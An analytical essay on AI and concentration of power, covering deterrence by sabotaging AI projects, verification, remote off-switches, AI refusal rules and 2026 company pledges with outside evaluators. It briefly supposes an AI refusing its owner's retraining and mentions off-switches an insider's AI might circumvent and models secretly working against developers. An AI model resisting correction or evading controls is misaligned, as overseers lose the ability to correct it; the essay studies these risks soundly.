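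A kind ruler can also make mistakes that nobody else can correct. Suppose an elected government makes a serious mistake once every ten years on average, and critics and elections get each one corrected in five years. The country then has an average of half an uncorrected mistake at any time. If a ruler makes mistakes equally often but takes thirty years to correct each one, the average is three. To match the elected government, the ruler would have to make mistakes only a sixth as often.

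The economist Amartya Sen observed that major famines don't occur in functioning democracies with a free press. He argued that governments act in time when newspapers can report hunger and voters can punish leaders for it. China's famine continued from 1959 to 1961 while local officials sent false harvest figures to the capital and no opposition party could expose them.

AI might solve part of this problem by counting the grain itself. A ruler with excellent information could perhaps make far fewer practical mistakes than any elected government. Better information would help less if the ruler's values were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that people had built advanced AI in the 1960s and trained it on the moral views of the time, many of which we now reject. Most people then would have seen no problem with those views, and we may have similar blind spots. A kind ruler could invite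 criticism, but the critics could only give advice, and a ruler sure of being right might ignore it for decades.

### Sharing power without spreading weapons

Giving powerful AI to many people rather than one actor might protect them from a ruler, but the same abilities may also let one of them kill thousands. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons, though designing a molecule is much easier than making and using it.

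When many groups have a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them can decide what happens. Suppose several independent groups have equally capable AI, the chance that one comes to dominate the rest is 20 per cent divided by the number of groups, and each group has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster through malice or carelessness.

| Groups with the AI | One group dominates | At least one causes a disaster | Sum of the two risks |
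|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 39.4% | 39.6% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, the best number of groups here is six. If each group's chance of causing a disaster were only 0.005 per cent, the best number would be about 60. These numbers are invented, but they show why the right amount of sharing depends on what the AI can do. It might be sensible to restrict AI that can design viruses while giving journalists, courts and opposition parties AI that can find fraud in government accounts.

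Reducing the risk of power concentration can increase the risk of misuse. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for open-weight models. These models distribute power and reduce the number of single points of failure, but some could also enable serious misuse that nobody can monitor. Other models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. The paper adds that developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A mistaken decision to keep a model closed is easier to reverse, provided that those who benefit from it are willing to reverse it or can be made to.

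Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that companies restrict access to a model by offering it over the internet, checking who customers are and blocking dangerous requests. This protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company keeps the unrestricted version. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This probably made attacks by outsiders less likely, but it also meant that only a few people had an unusual ability.

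Several parties can share control of a single AI system. If six parties each had their own system, any one of them could cause a disaster, whereas a reckless party could do much less with a shared system that acted only when all six agreed. Hendrycks and colleagues favour something similar, in which a democratically accountable body controls any extremely dangerous systems that exist. But the six might be unable to agree in an emergency, and they could still join forces against everyone else.

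### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about concentrating power

Leading AI companies have acknowledged the risk in their own rules. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to avoiding uses of AI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. According to *PowerBench*, OpenAI's 2026 policies also prohibit eroding civic participation. This rule is narrower than the charter's commitment, since a company could gain a decisive lead in weapons or manufacturing without interfering in elections.

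In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier or official might refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether people are acting openly. These questions are easy to answer for a secret coup but harder for a president who gains emergency powers through a lawful vote.

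Models may also apply such principles inconsistently. *PowerBench* cites work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin. Even models developed in the United States showed this shift. The finding is about the opinions that models express, so it doesn't show that they would help with a coup.

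A refusal built into a public model can stop a customer who has no other AI of similar ability. It protects less against the company that trains the model, which could train another version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's instruction that its models refuse even Anthropic would restrain an executive only if other people could find out which version was running and stop the executive from replacing it.

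## Whether commitments made in advance could hold

Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone take control, even Anthropic. This is a promise about what the company will do if it ever gets far enough ahead to take control itself. Other companies and governments could make similar promises while they still need one another. People who want the eventual winner to share its gains or respect their rights have to secure this beforehand, because it will be too late to bargain once the winner needs nobody else.

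### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Suppose two rivals are in a winner-takes-all race for control of everything AI will produce, which is worth 100, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each rival's satisfaction is the square root of its wealth, so the first units matter much more than the last. Without an agreement, each has an expected satisfaction of ½ × √100 = 5. If they agree that the winner will hand over half, each is sure of 50, which gives a satisfaction of √50, or about 7.1, so both prefer to share even though neither cares about the other.

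A certain 25 would satisfy each of them as much as the race does, since √25 is also 5. They would therefore gain from a sharing rule even if it wasted nearly half of the total. The gain shrinks as one of them pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
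| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would still give up a little to protect itself against losing, but one that is certain to win has no reason to give up anything.

Overconfidence could prevent a deal between equals. If each rival thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each demands 64 units, and there isn't enough for both. This happens whenever both put their own chances above about 71 per cent. A deal also depends on the rivals' aims. The builder described earlier, who values the last unit as much as the first, expects the same 50 units on average from racing as from sharing. It would prefer to share only if it had some other reason, such as a 30 per cent risk that a race would end in a disaster that left nothing, which a deal would let both sides avoid by slowing down.

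In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which a company would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The promise costs almost nothing to make today, because no company expects profits on that scale soon.

### Why the winner would break the deal

Fearon's commitment problem applies here too. After the race, the winner has 100 units and owes the loser 50. Handing over the 50 would reduce the winner's satisfaction from 10 to 7.1, and the loser can no longer force it to do so.

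An honest rival might still accept a deal with another that it only partly trusts. If it wins, it keeps its word and is left with 7.1. If it loses, it gets 7.1 only if the other side keeps its word. The deal is better for it than the race as long as it thinks the other side is at least 41 per cent likely to do so.

A selfish winner that owes 50, half of what it won, will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 50 by breaking it. So someone else must still be able to seize, destroy or withhold more than half of its winnings. Under premise 1, nobody can do this to a controller. Commitments can therefore work only by preventing anyone from gaining full control, which requires others to keep some power.

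### Sharing the AI itself

Rivals could own the winning project jointly or all have access to its AI. Joint ownership gives each of them a legal claim, which helps only while a court can enforce it. Access lets them use the AI without the winner's permission, but only if they hold their own copies and have enough chips to run them.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes a consortium of companies and states. Members would register their plans before any large training run and pool their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the pool within 72 hours of the breach being confirmed, and would face limits on its computing power. Full membership might require at least 20 per cent of the computing power of today's leading companies, and systems that reach 80 per cent of the best scores on standard tests. Most countries could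 not meet these conditions, so they would depend on the members' goodwill.

Young also gives three conditions under which members would keep cooperating:

- The benefit of shared knowledge must be large compared with members' fear of one another's progress.
- Verification must not cost too much.
- The punishment for leaving must be severe enough.

In Young's notation, a member gets μβ each period from cooperating and λα from going it alone, and the punishment is ξ. The condition about shared knowledge is μβ > μγ + ξ, where γ is how much openness speeds up a member's own work. The condition about punishment is ξ ≥ λα/δ, where δ is the discount factor. If going it alone brings 4 and δ is 0.8, the punishment must be at least 5 and cooperating must bring more than 5.

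So whenever Young's conditions hold, a member gets more from cooperating than from acting alone, even without punishment. The theorem doesn't show how to keep a member who would gain by leaving, which is the winner's situation. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that members see every breach, although in the model an audit misses one in five.

An agreement to share AI can bind a winner only if other parties keep working copies of the AI, the chips to run them, and the skill to go on improving them. A member whose AI had begun to improve itself very quickly could leave the agreement and lose only what the others would have added to its AI, which by then might be nothing.

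### Checking from outside

Inspectors can find out whether someone is breaking a promise, but they can't make anyone keep it. Verification can bind an actor in control of transformative AI only if that actor can't choose the inspectors, decide what they see or stop them from publishing. Someone must also be able to act on what the inspectors find.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a weapons programme of about 40,000 people. Western governments learned how large it was only when defectors told them. An AI project might be easier to find while it needs huge data centres, but harder if AI does the work and few people could defect.

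Faster progress also gives inspectors less time to catch a cheat. Suppose they audit a tenth of all projects each month, chosen at random, and an audit catches a cheat 80 per cent of the time, as Young assumes. A cheat then has an 8 per cent chance of exposure each month. If it needs a year to gain a decisive lead, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of catching it first. If automated research cuts this to two months, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

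Inspectors who were always on site could do better, but they might learn trade or military secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, in a proposal it calls speculative, that an AI could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspecting AI.

### Threatening to stop the leader

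In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on threats. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner complete dominance or to escape its owner's control. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail, then openly attack its computers or their power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.

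The threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that hiding a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. The paper still calls for states to agree not to hide data centres this way, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles.

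"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends putting data centres far from cities, allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake, and giving several states a joint off-switch. It describes the standoff between states as unlikely to last for decades, but meant to give them time and a reason to agree on something better.

Critics doubt that states would carry out the threat to attack a rival's project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there would be too many targets and too little information about the rival's progress. Suppose, for example, that a state would lose 100 if the project succeeded and 30 from retaliation if it attacked. If it gives the project a 50 per cent chance of success and its attack an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, it expects attacking to save 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. This is more than it would lose from retaliation,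 so the threat is believable. If the rival spreads its chips over many sites and the attack has only a 40 per cent chance of working, attacking saves 20 and the threat is not believable. The same is true if the state wrongly thinks that the project has only a 20 per cent chance of success, because even an attack with an 80 per cent chance of working would then save only 16.

Developers are also finding ways to train AI across several data centres and to get more out of the same chips, so a dangerous project may become harder to detect and attack. In the simulations in Sytsma's RAND study, late intervention had little effect during an intelligence explosion, so a state that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Even a successful standoff restrains only states that threaten one another, and would not stop a president from using a permitted level of AI against his own parliament.

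A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence tries to answer several of these objections. States would set up an international organisation that held most of the chips used for advanced AI, in a few closely monitored sites far from cities. The organisation could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. To stop the organisation, a minority of states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the chips remotely, and any state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites if the switches failed.

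The low threshold makes the organisation hard to capture. If there are ten members and any three can vote to switch off the chips, someone who wanted to use the chips to take control would have to win over or disable eight members. If six votes were needed, winning over or disabling five members would be enough. But a low threshold also lets three members shut down systems that everyone depends on, or threaten to do so unless they get a larger share.

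The proposal would put most of what a controller needs in one place. It would also give the organisation a small, fast-moving executive at first, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled heavy industry in six countries after the Second World War. The off-switches would have to keep working even if an insider used the organisation's own AI to look for ways around them.

Setting up the system would also be dangerous. Under the proposal, Britain, France and other European states would press the leading powers to join by warning that they might eventually attack AI projects outside the system. Its author expects that a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to be able to overcome other states' nuclear forces, which would leave time for gradual pressure. An intelligence explosion could make that period much shorter. The author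 is unsure whether the plan would do more good than harm.

Deterrence of any kind can bind a winner only if its rivals keep weapons that it can't disable and know enough about its progress to use them in time.

### AI that refuses to help

If every copy of the best AI refuses to help anyone seize power, someone who wants to seize it must first produce a version that will help. That takes time and probably requires engineers, who might tell others about the plan.

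How useful this delay is depends on whether and how often outsiders check which version is running and how the company is training it. Suppose it takes three months to train the refusal out of a model. Monthly checks would give outsiders at least two chances to notice, but if they check once a year, the company will probably finish before they return. A company could also avoid the delay by keeping an older, obedient model in reserve, if everyone else's AI were weaker than that model.

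For a commitment made in advance to hold, the winner must not have sole control of the training process, the record of which version is running, or the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that could shut themselves down if they detected tampering or a move to another country. Chips might similarly be designed to run a model only if several independent parties had approved it, though skilled engineers with unlimited time might bypass this restriction.

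An AI that also refused to let its owner retrain it would offer stronger protection, but nobody could then correct its mistakes.

### What happened to the promises of 2026

Leading AI companies' recent promises show how companies treat voluntary commitments that become inconvenient when rivals, courts and customers still have power over them. They can't show what a controller would do, because none of these companies has decisive control.

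Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it adopted a new policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Keeping such a pledge puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals haven't made one. The new policy still allows for a pause when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when other people would have the most to fear from it. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, and it can change the policy again.

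Anthropic has since paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence that the company will sometimes accept a delay without a binding pledge, though they were much smaller than a halt to development.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

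A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

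Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already had a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic pays for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses.

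OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work of one of them. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The team can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently.

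These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

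*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment and didn't mention Altman's. Anthropic has so far kept its September promise more fully than OpenAI has, at least with METR. Both companies chose their own evaluators.

Much of this work is also aimed at a different danger. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. A model that helped OpenAI's leaders seize power could pass that investigation, because it would be doing what its developer wanted.

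OpenAI cited the White House accord, a commitment that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. None of these deadlines had arrived when they met, so the accord could be judged by little more than the fact that the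 parties were still working on it.

The accord lets the company hire the auditor. It also does not protect against the government that arranged it, which could itself become the controller.

California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's AI, citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike the evaluators, the state doesn't need OpenAI's invitation, and a court can order the company to hand over documents or change what it does.
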